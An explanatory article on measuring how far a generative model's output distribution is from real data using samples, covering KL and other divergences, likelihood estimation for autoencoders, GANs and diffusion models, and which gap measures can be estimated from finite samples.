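# Estimating how far a generative model is from real data using samples alone

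## Distributions, samples and divergences

A generative model is a program, today usually a neural network, that produces new text, images, sound or other data resembling a collection of real examples. Mathematically, it is a probability distribution over possible outputs, some of which are much more likely than others. Real data also have a distribution, and training aims to bring the model's distribution close to it. Estimating how close the two are is usually difficult because the evaluator has samples of real and generated data but no formula for either distribution.

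The data distribution P is the unknown distribution of real data, and the model distribution Q is the distribution of the model's output. The evaluator has n items from P and m items from Q, and wants to estimate the gap between P and Q themselves. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (Pillutla, Liu and colleagues, 2023) poses the problem this way for text and images, and assumes that every item is an independent draw from its distribution. This is easy to arrange for Q by running the model again, but it is an idealisation for P because real data can contain many copies, as a collection of web pages does.

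Q describes the output of the whole system, so it depends on the decoding settings as well as the network. A language model computes probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), and a decoding rule then picks one. Top-K sampling discards all but the K most likely tokens, so some sentences that the network gives a small probability become impossible. Lowering the "temperature" shifts probability towards the most likely tokens.

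Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models*, compare statistical evaluation with benchmarks and human ratings. Benchmarks are easy to interpret but test a fixed list of tasks, and human ratings take labour. Statistical evaluation requires few resources and addresses the data distribution as a whole, but it does not capture some qualitative aspects of a model's behaviour. In their setting, the evaluator has the model itself and needs samples only from P, which makes evaluation easier than when only samples are available from both the model and P.

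### Density, support and sample averages

The density of a distribution, written p for P and q for Q, gives the probability of each outcome when the possible outcomes can be listed. When outcomes vary continuously, as brightness does in a photograph, the density gives probability per unit volume, which is the probability of a tiny region divided by the region's volume. The support of a distribution is the set of points where its density is above zero. The density ratio, r(x) = p(x)/q(x), is how many times more likely a point is under the data than under the model.

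Four outcomes are enough to show all of these at work:

| Outcome | p | q | r = p/q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The model gives outcomes 1 and 2 their correct probabilities. It produces outcome 3 half as often as it should and assigns the missing 0.1 of probability to outcome 4, which never occurs in real data. So the support of P is outcomes 1 to 3, and the support of Q is all four.

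Most measures of the gap are expectations, or averages over a distribution. The expectation of a quantity g under P weights each value g(x) by p(x). Anyone with a sample of n items from P can estimate it without knowing p, by computing g for every item and averaging the results. No explicit weights are needed because likely points appear more often in the sample. Another sample would give a somewhat different mean. Howard, Qi and Silva (2026) point out in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* that any metric computed on a finite test set is a random quantity whose spread the evaluator should estimate. For a mean, the typical error is the standard deviation of g divided by √n, so quadrupling the sample size halves the error.

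All this assumes that we can compute g. For the measures below, g is a function of the density ratio, and an evaluator with only samples knows neither p nor q.

### Implicit models

*f-GAN* (Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka, 2016) points out that sampling from a model and computing its density at a given point are separate operations. A model may support one without the other. For example, an implicit model can produce samples but cannot compute the density at a point.

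The standard example is the generative adversarial network (GAN), introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow et al., 2014). It consists of two neural networks, a generator and a discriminator. The generator turns a list of random numbers z into an output G(z), such as an image. The discriminator receives an item and estimates the probability that it came from the real data. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell real items from generated ones, and the generator to produce outputs that the discriminator misclassifies. After training, the generator can produce any number of images from new random numbers. These images follow a distribution Q, but no part of the system computes q(x) for an image x, which Goodfellow and colleagues list among the method's disadvantages.

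Implicit models are older than GANs. In *Learning in Implicit Generative Models*, Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan (2016) take the distinction between implicit models and "prescribed" models, which specify a density, from a 1984 paper by Diggle and Gratton. They note that simulators in climate science, ecology and population genetics are naturally implicit. According to *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2018), the categories overlap because some models have both an explicit density and a simple sampling procedure. Examples include a normal distribution and a language model sampled from its unaltered next-token probabilities.

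*From GAN to WGAN* (2019) gives the example of a GAN generator that turns 100 random numbers into a 64-by-64 image. Each image has 4,096 pixels, but only 100 numbers vary, so the generator's support, the set of images it can produce, is a thin sheet in a 4,096-dimensional space. The sheet has zero volume, so the generator's distribution has no density in the sense of probability per unit volume. Real images probably fill little of the space either, because neighbouring pixels depend heavily on one another.

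### f-divergences and KL divergence

A divergence is a number that is zero when two distributions are identical and otherwise positive. It need not be symmetric, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. The family that matters most here is that of the f-divergences, which compare P and Q through the density ratio alone:

D_f(P‖Q) = the average, over points x from Q, of f(p(x)/q(x)).

Here f is any convex function (one whose graph never bends downwards) with f(1) = 0. If P and Q are identical, the ratio r is 1 everywhere, so the average of f(r) is f(1), which is zero. If they differ but Q covers everything in P, r still averages 1 over Q. Because f is convex, the average of f(r) is never below f of the average, so the result cannot be negative. Different choices of f penalize ratios away from 1 differently.

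With f(u) = u ln u the result is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Multiplying (p/q) ln(p/q) by the weight q leaves p ln(p/q), so the same quantity is also an average over P:

KL(P‖Q) = the average, over points x from P, of ln(p(x)/q(x)).

The natural logarithm gives the divergence in nats, and one bit is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats. A term with p = 0 counts as zero, and a term with p > 0 and q = 0 counts as infinite.

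In the four-outcome example, outcomes 1 and 2 contribute nothing because ln 1 = 0, and outcome 4 drops out because p = 0. Only outcome 3 contributes, so KL(P‖Q) = 0.2 ln 2 ≈ 0.139 nats. An evaluator who knew both densities could also estimate this by averaging ln r over draws from P. If 23 of 100 draws land on outcome 3, the estimate is 0.23 ln 2 ≈ 0.159 nats. Its error of about 0.02 is unremarkable, since the standard error at this sample size is about 0.028.

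The reverse divergence, KL(Q‖P), averages ln(q/p) over the model's output. Outcome 4 contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1/0), which is infinite. KL(Q‖P) would be infinite even if the model produced outcome 4 only once in a billion draws.

### What each direction penalises

KL(P‖Q) is an average over real data, so it is large when real items are rare or absent in the model's output. KL(Q‖P) is an average over generated data, so it is large when the model produces things that are rare or absent in real data. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) write in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* that KL(P‖Q) gives a model an extremely high penalty for leaving out part of the data and an extremely low one for fake-looking samples, while KL(Q‖P) does the reverse.

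*Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) gives an identity for the case where a distribution P is another distribution Q restricted to a set A, which is KL(P‖Q) = −ln Q(A). Let P be the data distribution and Q a model that outputs garbage half the time and is otherwise perfect. P is then Q restricted to the non-garbage, so KL(P‖Q) = −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69 nats. At 99 per cent garbage it is still only 4.6 nats. But if the same model produced no garbage and left out a single kind of real item, however rare, KL(P‖Q) would be infinite. The reverse divergence, KL(Q‖P), can stay low when a model omits most of the data. It is 4.6 nats for a model that reproduces one hundredth of the data perfectly and never generates the rest.

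Top-K sampling makes KL(P‖Q) infinite if people ever write a sentence containing a token that the rule discards, because the model cannot produce that sentence. This is true even though the rule may have made the typical output more plausible. KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P) each miss a serious kind of failure, so some evaluators record both errors along a curve called the divergence frontier.

Researchers often call KL(P‖Q) "mode-covering" and KL(Q‖P) "mode-seeking", a mode being a peak of the distribution. The terms describe what happens when someone fits a model that is too simple for the data. Nowozin and colleagues fitted a single bell curve to a mixture of several. The best fit under KL(P‖Q) had a standard deviation of 1.83, while the best fit under KL(Q‖P) was narrower, at 1.63, and had a different mean. Which curve was closer to the data depended on the direction of the divergence. The curve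 trained on KL(P‖Q) had the lower KL(P‖Q), 0.281 against 0.352, but the higher KL(Q‖P), 0.342 against 0.241.

Labels such as "mode-seeking" do not reliably predict how a trained model will behave. GANs produce sharp samples and settle on few modes even when they minimise KL(P‖Q). The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs therefore drops the explanation, once accepted by many researchers, that GANs make sharp pictures because of the divergence their training minimises. *One-step Diffusion Models with f-Divergence Distribution Matching* (2025) adds that most classifications of divergences as mode-seeking rest on empirical observation. This matters less to an evaluator than to someone training a model, because an evaluator compares a fixed P and Q and does not need to predict where an optimiser would end up.

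### Jensen-Shannon, total variation and Rényi

Three other measures are common. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average of KL(P‖M) and KL(Q‖M), where M is the equal mixture of P and Q, and it never exceeds ln 2. Total variation is half the summed absolute difference between p and q, which equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one event. Van Erven and Harremoës leave out the half, so published values can differ by a factor of two. The Rényi divergence of order α is 1/(α − 1) times the logarithm of the sum, or integral, of p^α q^(1−α). It approaches KL as α approaches 1 and puts more weight on large values of p/q as α grows.

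| Measure | Value for the four outcomes |
|---|---|
| KL(P‖Q) | 0.139 |
| KL(Q‖P) | infinite |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.043 |
| Total variation | 0.1 |
| Rényi of P from Q, order 2 | 0.182 |

The bounded measures stay finite where KL does not, but they can fail to show how close P and Q are. Arjovsky and Bottou consider the case where P and Q lie on two thin sheets that may cross but are not flush with each other anywhere. Both KL divergences are then infinite and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is exactly ln 2, its maximum, however near the sheets are. A generator could therefore produce excellent images and still get the worst possible score on all three divergences.

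### Two normal distributions

A pair of bell curves shows what happens when the supports coincide. Let P be the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let Q have the same variance and mean μ. Both give some density to every point on the line, so neither direction of KL can be infinite. The logarithm of the density ratio at x is

ln(p(x)/q(x)) = (x − μ)²/2 − x²/2 = μ²/2 − μx.

The average of x under P is zero, so KL(P‖Q) = μ²/2. The two curves are mirror images, so KL(Q‖P) is the same. Van Erven and Harremoës give a general formula for the Rényi divergence of order α between normal distributions, which reduces to αμ²/2 in this case.

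With μ = 1, the curves overlap heavily and KL is 0.5 nats. With μ = 10, KL is 50 nats, and at x = 0 the data density is e⁵⁰ (about 5 × 10²¹) times the model density. A classifier that guesses each point's origin by whether it lies above or below 5 would be wrong about three times in ten million, so total variation is almost exactly 1. Moving the means to 20 apart raises KL to 200 nats but barely changes total variation.

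That complicates the interpretation of an experiment by Arjovsky and Bottou. They trained a GAN on images for 1, 10 and 25 passes through the data, froze the generator each time, and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The discriminator's error fell quickly towards zero, and its accuracy sometimes reached 100% in fewer than 50 training steps, even against the generator whose samples looked very good. They take this as a sign that the distributions lie on thin sheets, in which case KL is infinite. That is plausible given how GANs work, but two unit-variance normal distributions with means 10 apart would also look perfectly separable in any sample of ordinary size, and their KL divergence is finite, at 50 nats.

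## What can be computed from samples and what needs the model's density

Because ln(p/q) = ln p − ln q, the KL divergence KL(P‖Q) splits into two terms:

KL(P‖Q) = −H(P) − (the average, over points x from P, of ln q(x)).

H(P) is the entropy of the data, the average of −ln p(x) over P, and measures how unpredictable real items are. The rest of the formula, including its minus sign, is the cross-entropy. An evaluator who can compute ln q(x) can estimate the cross-entropy by averaging over a sample of real data, but the entropy depends on p, which the evaluator does not know.

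In the four-outcome example, the entropy is 1.0297 nats and the cross-entropy is 1.1683 nats. The difference, 0.1386 nats, is the KL divergence. *Towards accurate extreme event likelihoods from diffusion model climate emulators* (2026) uses this split to show that the cross-entropy cannot fall below the entropy of the data. Someone who measured only the cross-entropy could not tell a perfect model of very unpredictable data from a poor model of predictable data.

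The entropy matters less for comparing models, because it is the same for all of them. Suppose a second model gives the four outcomes probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Its cross-entropy is 1.1412 nats, 0.027 lower than the first model's, and its KL divergence is lower by the same amount. Researchers therefore often compare models by their log-likelihood, the average log density on held-out data. For language models they usually report perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy. Aiyer and colleagues show that perplexity can fail to rank models correctly even with large samples.

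The log-likelihood of continuous data also depends on the units. Rescaling the 784 pixels of a small image from 0–255 to 0–1 multiplies every density by 255⁷⁸⁴. This adds about 4,344 nats to every model's log-likelihood but doesn't change the differences between models.

### The model's density as a sum or integral

Computing the cross-entropy requires a normalised density, one that adds up to 1 over all possible outcomes. This density is harder to compute for some types of model than for others.

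The probability of a text under a language model is easy to compute. At each position, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the program converts the scores into probabilities by dividing by their total, which has only tens of thousands of terms. The probability of the whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities.

An energy-based model assigns each outcome x an energy E(x), which is low for plausible outcomes. Its density is q(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z, where the normalising constant Z is the sum of exp(−E) over all outcomes. For black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, that sum has 2⁷⁸⁴ terms, or about 10²³⁶. The average log-likelihood of a test set is the negative of its average energy, minus ln Z. Z therefore needs to be estimated only once for the whole test set, whereas models with hidden variables need a separate calculation for each test item, as *Efficient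 Methods for Unsupervised Learning of Probabilistic Models* (2012) explains.

A variational autoencoder is a model of the hidden-variable kind. It draws a list of random numbers z from a simple distribution q(z), and a network called the decoder turns z into a distribution q(x|z) over outputs. Many values of z could have produced the same image, so the density adds up their contributions:

q(x) = ∫ q(x|z) q(z) dz.

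The autoencoder also has an encoder, a network that estimates which values of z are likely to have produced x. The encoder can be used to compute a lower bound on ln q(x), but the gap between the bound and the true value can differ from model to model. Wu, Burda and colleagues (2016), in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models*, measured a refined version of this bound on two autoencoders trained on handwritten digits. The bound was below their best estimate of ln q(x) by about 165 nats for the larger autoencoder and about 219 for the smaller one.

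A GAN's outputs lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the data space, so they have no ordinary density. The usual remedy is to add Gaussian noise with variance σ² to every output. This gives a usable density, but it describes the GAN with noise added, and its value depends on σ.

### Annealed importance sampling

The obvious estimate of the hidden-variable integral, the average of q(x|z) over many values of z drawn from q(z), is right on average but usually far too low. Suppose one z in a million produces something close to x and the others contribute nothing. With 10,000 draws, the estimate is zero 99 per cent of the time and about 100 times too high otherwise. For a GAN with added noise, this method is the same as kernel density estimation, which places a small Gaussian bump on each generated sample and adds them up. It was the standard way to evaluate such models in 2016.

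Annealed importance sampling, published by Radford Neal in 2001, moves towards the relevant values of z gradually. It uses a series of functions q(z) q(x|z)^β, with β rising from 0 to 1 in small steps. For each test item x, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw z from q(z) and set a weight w to 1.
2. Raise β slightly, and multiply w by q(x|z) raised to the power of the increase.
3. Move z at random, using a rule that preserves the distribution proportional to q(z) q(x|z)^β at the new β.
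4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until β reaches 1.

The average of w over independent runs is an unbiased estimate of q(x). It is more stable than the simple average because each step compares two nearly identical distributions.

The method takes a lot of computation. For each image, Wu and colleagues used 16 runs and 10,000 intermediate distributions, and each random move took ten small steps, for a total of about 1.6 million steps through the decoder.

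They also checked the error, using images that the model itself generated. For such an image, the evaluator knows one z that produced it and can run the procedure in reverse from there. The forward estimate of ln q(x) tends to be too low and the reverse estimate too high, so the gap between them bounds the error. The table gives their average log-likelihoods in nats for 1,000 real test digits, and the gaps measured on generated digits.

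| Model | Annealed importance sampling | Kernel density | Forward–reverse gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, 50 hidden variables | 991 | 351 | 1.5 |
| Autoencoder, 10 hidden variables | 705 | 409 | 0.8 |
| GAN, 50 hidden variables | 627 | 300 | 10.0 |
| GAN, 10 hidden variables | 329 | 260 | 0.9 |

Kernel density estimation ranked the smaller autoencoder above the larger one, although the larger one's log-likelihood was almost 300 nats higher. The small gaps do not guarantee equal accuracy on real images, but an error of several hundred nats would be surprising.

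The log-likelihoods are hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues could not tell the two GANs' samples apart by eye, despite a difference of almost 300 nats. The larger GAN also had an obvious imbalance, with 37 ones and a single two in a batch of 100 samples. But producing a digit ten times too rarely lowers the log-likelihood of each image of that digit by at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats, which is small compared with the 364 nats between this GAN and the larger autoencoder. The log-likelihoods also depend on the noise assumption. All the models in the table used the same amount of noise for every pixel. An autoencoder that could vary the noise from pixel to pixel reached at least 2,200 nats, which it could do partly by learning that pixels at the edge of the image are almost always black.

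*Bounding the Test Log-Likelihood of Generative Models* (2013) warns that annealed importance sampling usually makes models look better than they are, while Wu and colleagues treat its result as a lower bound on the log-likelihood. Both can be right, because the method tends to underestimate a logarithm that differs by type of model. In a hidden-variable model, that logarithm is the log-likelihood, ln q(x). In an energy-based model, it is ln Z, which is subtracted in the log-likelihood, so an underestimate makes the model look better than it is. *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs* (2024) applies the method to more recent GANs and also treats the result as a lower bound.

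### Likelihoods of diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. The usual sampler adds fresh randomness at every step, and nobody can compute its density exactly at a given point. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) offers a deterministic alternative, which uses a differential equation to move each point along a smooth path between noise and data.

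To find ln q(x), the evaluator follows the path from the image x back to noise. The noise has a known normal distribution, so its log density is easy to compute. The evaluator then adds a correction for the change in volume along the path. If the flow stretches the neighbourhood of x to ten times its volume on the way to noise, the density at x is ten times the density at the end of the path, and the correction is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. In general, the correction is the rate at which the flow expands volume, integrated along the path from x to noise.

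That expansion rate takes the most computation. For data with D dimensions, the computation needed for an exact value grows with D², according to *StAD* (Jagwani, Thorp and colleagues, 2026). Estimating it with random vectors takes computation that grows with D, but the estimate is noisy. The evaluator must also repeat the calculation along the path. *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models* (Ai, He and colleagues, 2025) puts the requirement at 100 to 1,000 network evaluations for an accurate likelihood of one item.

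The resulting density belongs to the deterministic sampler. *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) treats the random and deterministic samplers as two separate probabilistic models built on one network. They would produce the same distribution if the network were perfect. In practice, an evaluator who generates images with one sampler and computes likelihoods with the other evaluates two different distributions. *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) adds that the numerical solution of the equation is also approximate.

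Good samples do not guarantee a good likelihood. *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (2022) discusses a type of diffusion model whose random sampler produced the best images of its time. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the deterministic version of this model had a cross-entropy of about 3.45 bits per dimension (bits divided by the number of colour values in the image). A comparable type of model had a better (lower) cross-entropy of 3.13. The difference is about 980 bits per photograph.

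Recent work has tried to speed up these likelihood calculations. Taking fewer steps along the path does not work by itself. In experiments by Ai and colleagues, a model that scored 3.12 bits per dimension with 1,024 steps scored −9.93 with eight, which is impossible because it implies probabilities above 1. They trained a network to predict the expansion over long stretches of the path. One version scored 3.12 with eight steps and 2.87 with four, while another, which produced better images, scored 2.38 and 1.34. These differences can exceed the 0.32 that separated the two types of diffusion model, so these fast likelihoods are not yet a safe basis for ranking models.

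Jagwani and colleagues keep the full path but train a network to predict the expansion rate at each point, which gave less noisy likelihoods than estimating the rate with random vectors. *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* (2026) describes two alternatives, training an extra network to learn how the log density changes over time or computing the density along the random sampler's own path.

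### Quantities that also need the data density

All these methods supply q, but most measures of the gap need p as well. The reverse divergence splits in the same way as before:

KL(Q‖P) = −H(Q) − (the average, over points x from Q, of ln p(x)).

An evaluator who knows the model's density q can estimate the entropy H(Q) from generated samples. The other term in KL(Q‖P) is the average of log p over generated samples, so computing it requires the data density p at each of those points. This term doesn't cancel when the evaluator compares two models, because it is averaged over each model's own samples.

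The divergence frontier, the curve that shows both kinds of error, has the same problem. Its coordinates are KL(P‖R_λ) and KL(Q‖R_λ), where R_λ = λP + (1−λ)Q is a mixture of the data distribution P and the model distribution Q. Splitting KL(P‖R_λ) leaves the average of ln(λp(x) + (1−λ)q(x)), which still contains the unknown data density p.

Dividing through by q simplifies matters. Both coordinates then depend on p and q only through the density ratio r = p/q:

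KL(P‖R_λ) = the average over P of ln(r/(λr + 1 − λ)),

KL(Q‖R_λ) = the average over Q of −ln(λr + 1 − λ).

In the four-outcome example with λ = 1/2, outcomes 1 and 2 have r = 1 and contribute nothing. The first coordinate is 0.2 × ln(4/3), or 0.058 nats. The second is −0.1 × ln 1.5 − 0.1 × ln 0.5, or 0.029 nats. The second coordinate is finite even though KL(Q‖P) is infinite, because the mixture gives some probability to outcome 4.

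Pillutla and colleagues prove that each coordinate is an f-divergence. *Precision-Recall Curves Using Information Divergence Frontiers* (Djolonga, Lucic and colleagues, 2020) expresses a wider family of frontiers, based on Rényi divergences, as functions of the same ratio. The table shows what each quantity requires.

| Quantity | Function to average | Samples needed | Densities needed |
|---|---|---|---|
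| Cross-entropy | −ln q | P | q |
| Difference in KL(P‖Q) between two models | ln q₂ − ln q₁ | P | q₁ and q₂ |
| KL(P‖Q) | ln r | P | p and q, or only r |
| KL(Q‖P) | −ln r | Q | p and q, or only r |
| KL(P‖R_λ) | ln(r/(λr + 1 − λ)) | P | p and q, or only r |
| KL(Q‖R_λ) | −ln(λr + 1 − λ) | Q | p and q, or only r |
| Total variation | the larger of 0 and 1 − r | Q | p and q, or only r |
| Gap in the average of a fixed feature, such as text length | the feature | P and Q | none |

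An evaluator therefore needs to estimate the ratio r, which is in some ways easier than estimating the two densities. The units cancel, so the 4,344 nats from rescaling the pixels disappear. An evaluator can also estimate r without knowing either density, for example by counting how many real and generated items fall in the same region. This requires samples from both P and Q, even for quantities averaged over only one of them.

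Even when both densities are known, samples are still needed, because no one can add up a function over every possible text or image. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) deals with two language models whose probabilities are both available. The simple method samples texts from one model and averages the log ratio of each text's probabilities under the two models. The paper's method also samples texts, but at each position it computes the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions. This removes the part of the noise that comes from the random choice of the next token.

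### Why a known q is not enough

Even a known q may be of little use if the decoding rule discards tokens, as top-K and nucleus sampling do. Nucleus sampling keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total, such as 0.95. If a real text contains even one discarded token, the measured cross-entropy is infinite.

A long human-written text is almost certain to contain a token that the truncated model discards, which makes the measured KL infinite. If people choose a discarded token at one position in 100, independently each time, the chance that a text of 1,000 tokens contains none is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. The true KL(P‖Q) is infinite too, so the measurement is correct, but it cannot distinguish a good truncated model from a bad one. Pillutla and colleagues add that likelihood-based measures do not work for beam search, a decoding method that extends several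 partial texts at once to look for a likely one, because it does not define probabilities for individual tokens.

The density p is also unknown, and one response is to use a strong model's probabilities instead. Pillutla and colleagues tried this to compute the MAUVE score, which summarises the divergence frontier as a number between 0 and 1. They used probabilities from GPT-2 xl, the largest of the GPT-2 language models that OpenAI released in 2019, and averaged the log ratios over human and generated web texts.

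The resulting scores had a rank correlation of only 0.430 with the standard MAUVE score, which uses samples alone (a rank correlation of 1 means that two measures put the systems in the same order). Their correlation with human ratings was 0.371 after a worst-case allowance for random variation. With the same allowance, the standard score's correlation with human ratings was between 0.714 and 0.857, depending on whether people judged how interesting, sensible or human-like the texts were. The stand-in method also rated unaltered sampling above nucleus sampling, which reverses the established order.

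If the model under test is GPT-2 xl itself with unaltered sampling, q is identical to the stand-in for p, so every ratio is 1 and the score is perfect, however far GPT-2 xl is from human writing. The method therefore favours models that resemble the stand-in.

Truncation causes the other problem. A human text x with q(x) = 0 contributes ln(1/λ) to KL(P‖R_λ), the largest contribution possible. Nucleus sampling gives zero probability to many long human texts, so it scores badly even if its output reads well. A better stand-in for p would not solve this problem, because even the true p gives ln(1/λ) for these texts.

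## What no estimator can learn from a finite sample

A sample average approaches the true average as the sample grows, but the evaluator has to stop at some size. For some measures of the gap between P and Q, a sample size fixed in advance is enough whatever the distributions are. No such size exists for KL divergence, even if the evaluator only wants to know which of two models is closer to the data.

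Aiyer and colleagues give this task a precise form. The evaluator has a complete description of two models, Q₁ and Q₂, and n independent items from the data distribution P, and has to pick one of the models. The evaluator also sets a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. A measure of the gap can then have any of three properties:

- It is strongly evaluable if some procedure, with probability at least 1 − δ, picks a model whose gap is at most the other model's gap plus ε.
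- It is weakly evaluable with factor c if the chosen model's gap is at most c times the other's, plus ε.
- It is estimable if some procedure computes the gap between P and a given model to within ε, again with probability at least 1 − δ.

The sample size n may depend on ε, δ and c, but the same n has to work for every P and every pair of models. An estimable measure is also strongly evaluable, because the evaluator can estimate both gaps and compare them.

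### The three-point construction

KL divergence is not weakly evaluable for any factor c. The proof needs only three outcomes and two models that differ on the two rare ones:

| Outcome | Q₁ | Q₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₀ | 1 − η − ηe^(−M) | 1 − η − ηe^(−M) |
| x₁ | ηe^(−M) | η |
| x₂ | η | ηe^(−M) |

Here η is a small probability and M is a large number. A coin toss decides whether the data distribution P is Q₁ or Q₂. If P is Q₁, then KL(P‖Q₁) = 0 and KL(P‖Q₂) = ηM(1 − e^(−M)). In the second divergence, x₀ contributes nothing because both models give it the same probability, x₂ contributes ηM, and x₁ subtracts ηMe^(−M). By symmetry, the two values swap if P is Q₂.

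With η = 10⁻⁶ and M = 10⁷, the wrong model's divergence is 10 nats. A sample of 10,000 real items has only about a 1 per cent chance of containing x₁ or x₂. Otherwise every item is x₀, which is equally likely under both models, so the evaluator can only guess. Any procedure therefore picks the wrong model at least 49 per cent of the time. Allowing a large factor c does not help, because c times the right model's divergence is still zero.

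A sample of a million real items would include at least one that reveals the divergence about 63 per cent of the time. But with η = 10⁻⁸ and M = 10⁹, the divergence is still 10 nats and the chance falls back to 1 per cent. For any sample size, a small enough η makes such an item unlikely to appear, and raising M in proportion keeps the divergence at 10 nats.

The evaluator in this proof knows both models completely. An evaluator who has only samples from the models can do no better, because someone who knows the models could generate those samples. No one can reliably estimate KL divergence in this setting either, because accurate estimates for both models would be enough to rank them.

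Rényi divergences of order above 1 fail in the same way, with less extreme numbers. With M = 40 and η = e⁻²⁰ (about 2 × 10⁻⁹), the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 20 nats, although the KL divergence is below 10⁻⁷ nats.

The KL example depends on an extremely small probability, e^(−10,000,000) times η. If the log ratio were at most 100 nats, an event with a probability of one in a million would add at most 0.0001 nats to the KL divergence. But top-K and nucleus sampling give some real texts a probability of zero, so the log ratio has no finite bound.

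*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls cross-entropy estimable and KL divergence not estimable, because only KL divergence contains the unknown data density. This is true in a weaker sense of "estimable", since for a fixed model with finite cross-entropy, the average of −ln q over real items converges to the cross-entropy as the sample grows. But the number of items needed depends on rare events, and in the three-point example the evaluator could not tell from the sample that 10,000 items were too few.

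### Distances built from bounded tests

A test here is a function that turns an item into a number, such as 1 if a program runs and 0 if it does not. If the number always lies between 0 and 1, an event with probability one in a million can change its average by at most one millionth. With such a test, about 4,600 real items are enough to estimate the average under P to within 0.02 with 95 per cent probability, whatever P is. The evaluator can estimate the average under Q as accurately as needed by generating more items.

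The bound is essential. If texts can be arbitrarily long, their average length is not even weakly evaluable, because one enormous text in a million could dominate the average. Capping the length solves this problem.

An integral probability metric uses a whole class of tests and takes the largest gap that any of them finds:

d(P, Q) = the maximum, over tests g in the class, of |average of g over P − average of g over Q|.

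The number of samples needed depends on how flexible the class of tests is. For yes/no tests, the usual measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of points on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Tests of the form "is the text longer than t words?" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such test answers yes for the shorter of two texts and no for the longer. Aiyer and colleagues show that a metric with a finite VC dimension d can be estimated from on the order of (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε² real items.

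For tests with intermediate values, the corresponding measure is the fat-shattering dimension, which counts a pattern only if the values clear their thresholds by a set margin. *Scale-Sensitive Shattering* (Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues, 2026) proves that every metric built from bounded tests is estimable if the fat-shattering dimension is finite at every margin, and is otherwise weakly evaluable with a factor of 3 and no smaller factor.

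Estimable metrics can still require very large samples. For any given function of ε, some estimable metric needs a sample that grows faster than that function as ε shrinks. With only N possible outcomes, though, about N/ε² real items are enough for every bounded metric. For 500 outcomes and ε = 0.05, that is about 200,000 items.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a popular metric of this kind. It starts from a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two items are. The tests are smooth functions built from the kernel, with a limit on their size. Tsuchida and Nielsen (2026), in *Generalising maximum mean discrepancy*, give the standard formula for its square, which removes the need to search through the tests:

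MMD² = average of k(x, x′) + average of k(y, y′) − 2 × average of k(x, y),

where x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ are independent draws from Q. To estimate it from samples, the evaluator averages the kernel over pairs of different real items, pairs of different generated items, and mixed pairs. No densities are needed.

Suppose P and Q are normal distributions with variance 1, and the kernel is exp(−(x − y)²/2). If the means are 1 apart, MMD² is 0.177. It is 1.155 whether the means are 10 or 20 apart, although the KL divergence rises from 50 to 200 nats. The bounded kernel makes MMD easy to estimate but insensitive to the distance between well-separated distributions. A wider kernel would distinguish means 10 apart from means 20 apart but would respond less to small differences.

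### Ranking by total variation

Total variation allows every test with values between 0 and 1, so it is too flexible to estimate when the number of outcomes is very large. Suppose there are 10¹² possible items and Q makes them all equally likely. P is either identical to Q, which makes the total variation 0, or uniform over a randomly chosen half of the items, which makes it 0.5. In both cases, 10,000 real items have at least a 99.99 per cent chance of all being different. A sample without repeats gives no clue to which case is true. The difficulty comes from the number of outcomes, since no single outcome has an unusual effect on the distance.

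Ranking two models is easier. Bousquet, Kane and Moran (2019), in *The Optimal Approximation Factor in Density Estimation*, credit the method to a 1985 paper by Yatracos. For two models, it works as follows:

1. Find the set A of outcomes that Q₁ makes more likely than Q₂ does.
2. Compute the probability of A under each model.
3. Measure the fraction of real items that fall in A.
4. Pick the model whose probability for A is closer to that fraction.

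The evaluator has to estimate only one probability under P, so it needs on the order of 1/ε² real items, regardless of the number of possible outcomes.

The factor of 3 comes from a short calculation. Suppose the method picks Q₁, and let t be the total variation between Q₂ and P. The probability of A differs by at most t between Q₂ and P. Since the method picked Q₁, that probability also differs by at most t between Q₁ and P, ignoring sampling error. It therefore differs by at most 2t between Q₁ and Q₂, and by the choice of A, this difference is the total variation between the two models. Since Q₁ is at most 2t from Q₂ and Q₂ is t from P, Q₁ is at most 3t from P. For example, the method could pick a model at a distance of 0.3 from P over one at 0.1.

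Bousquet and colleagues prove that no method that has to pick one of the two models can guarantee a smaller factor. An algorithm that may return another distribution, such as a blend of the two, can reach a factor of 2, but that doesn't help someone choosing between existing models.

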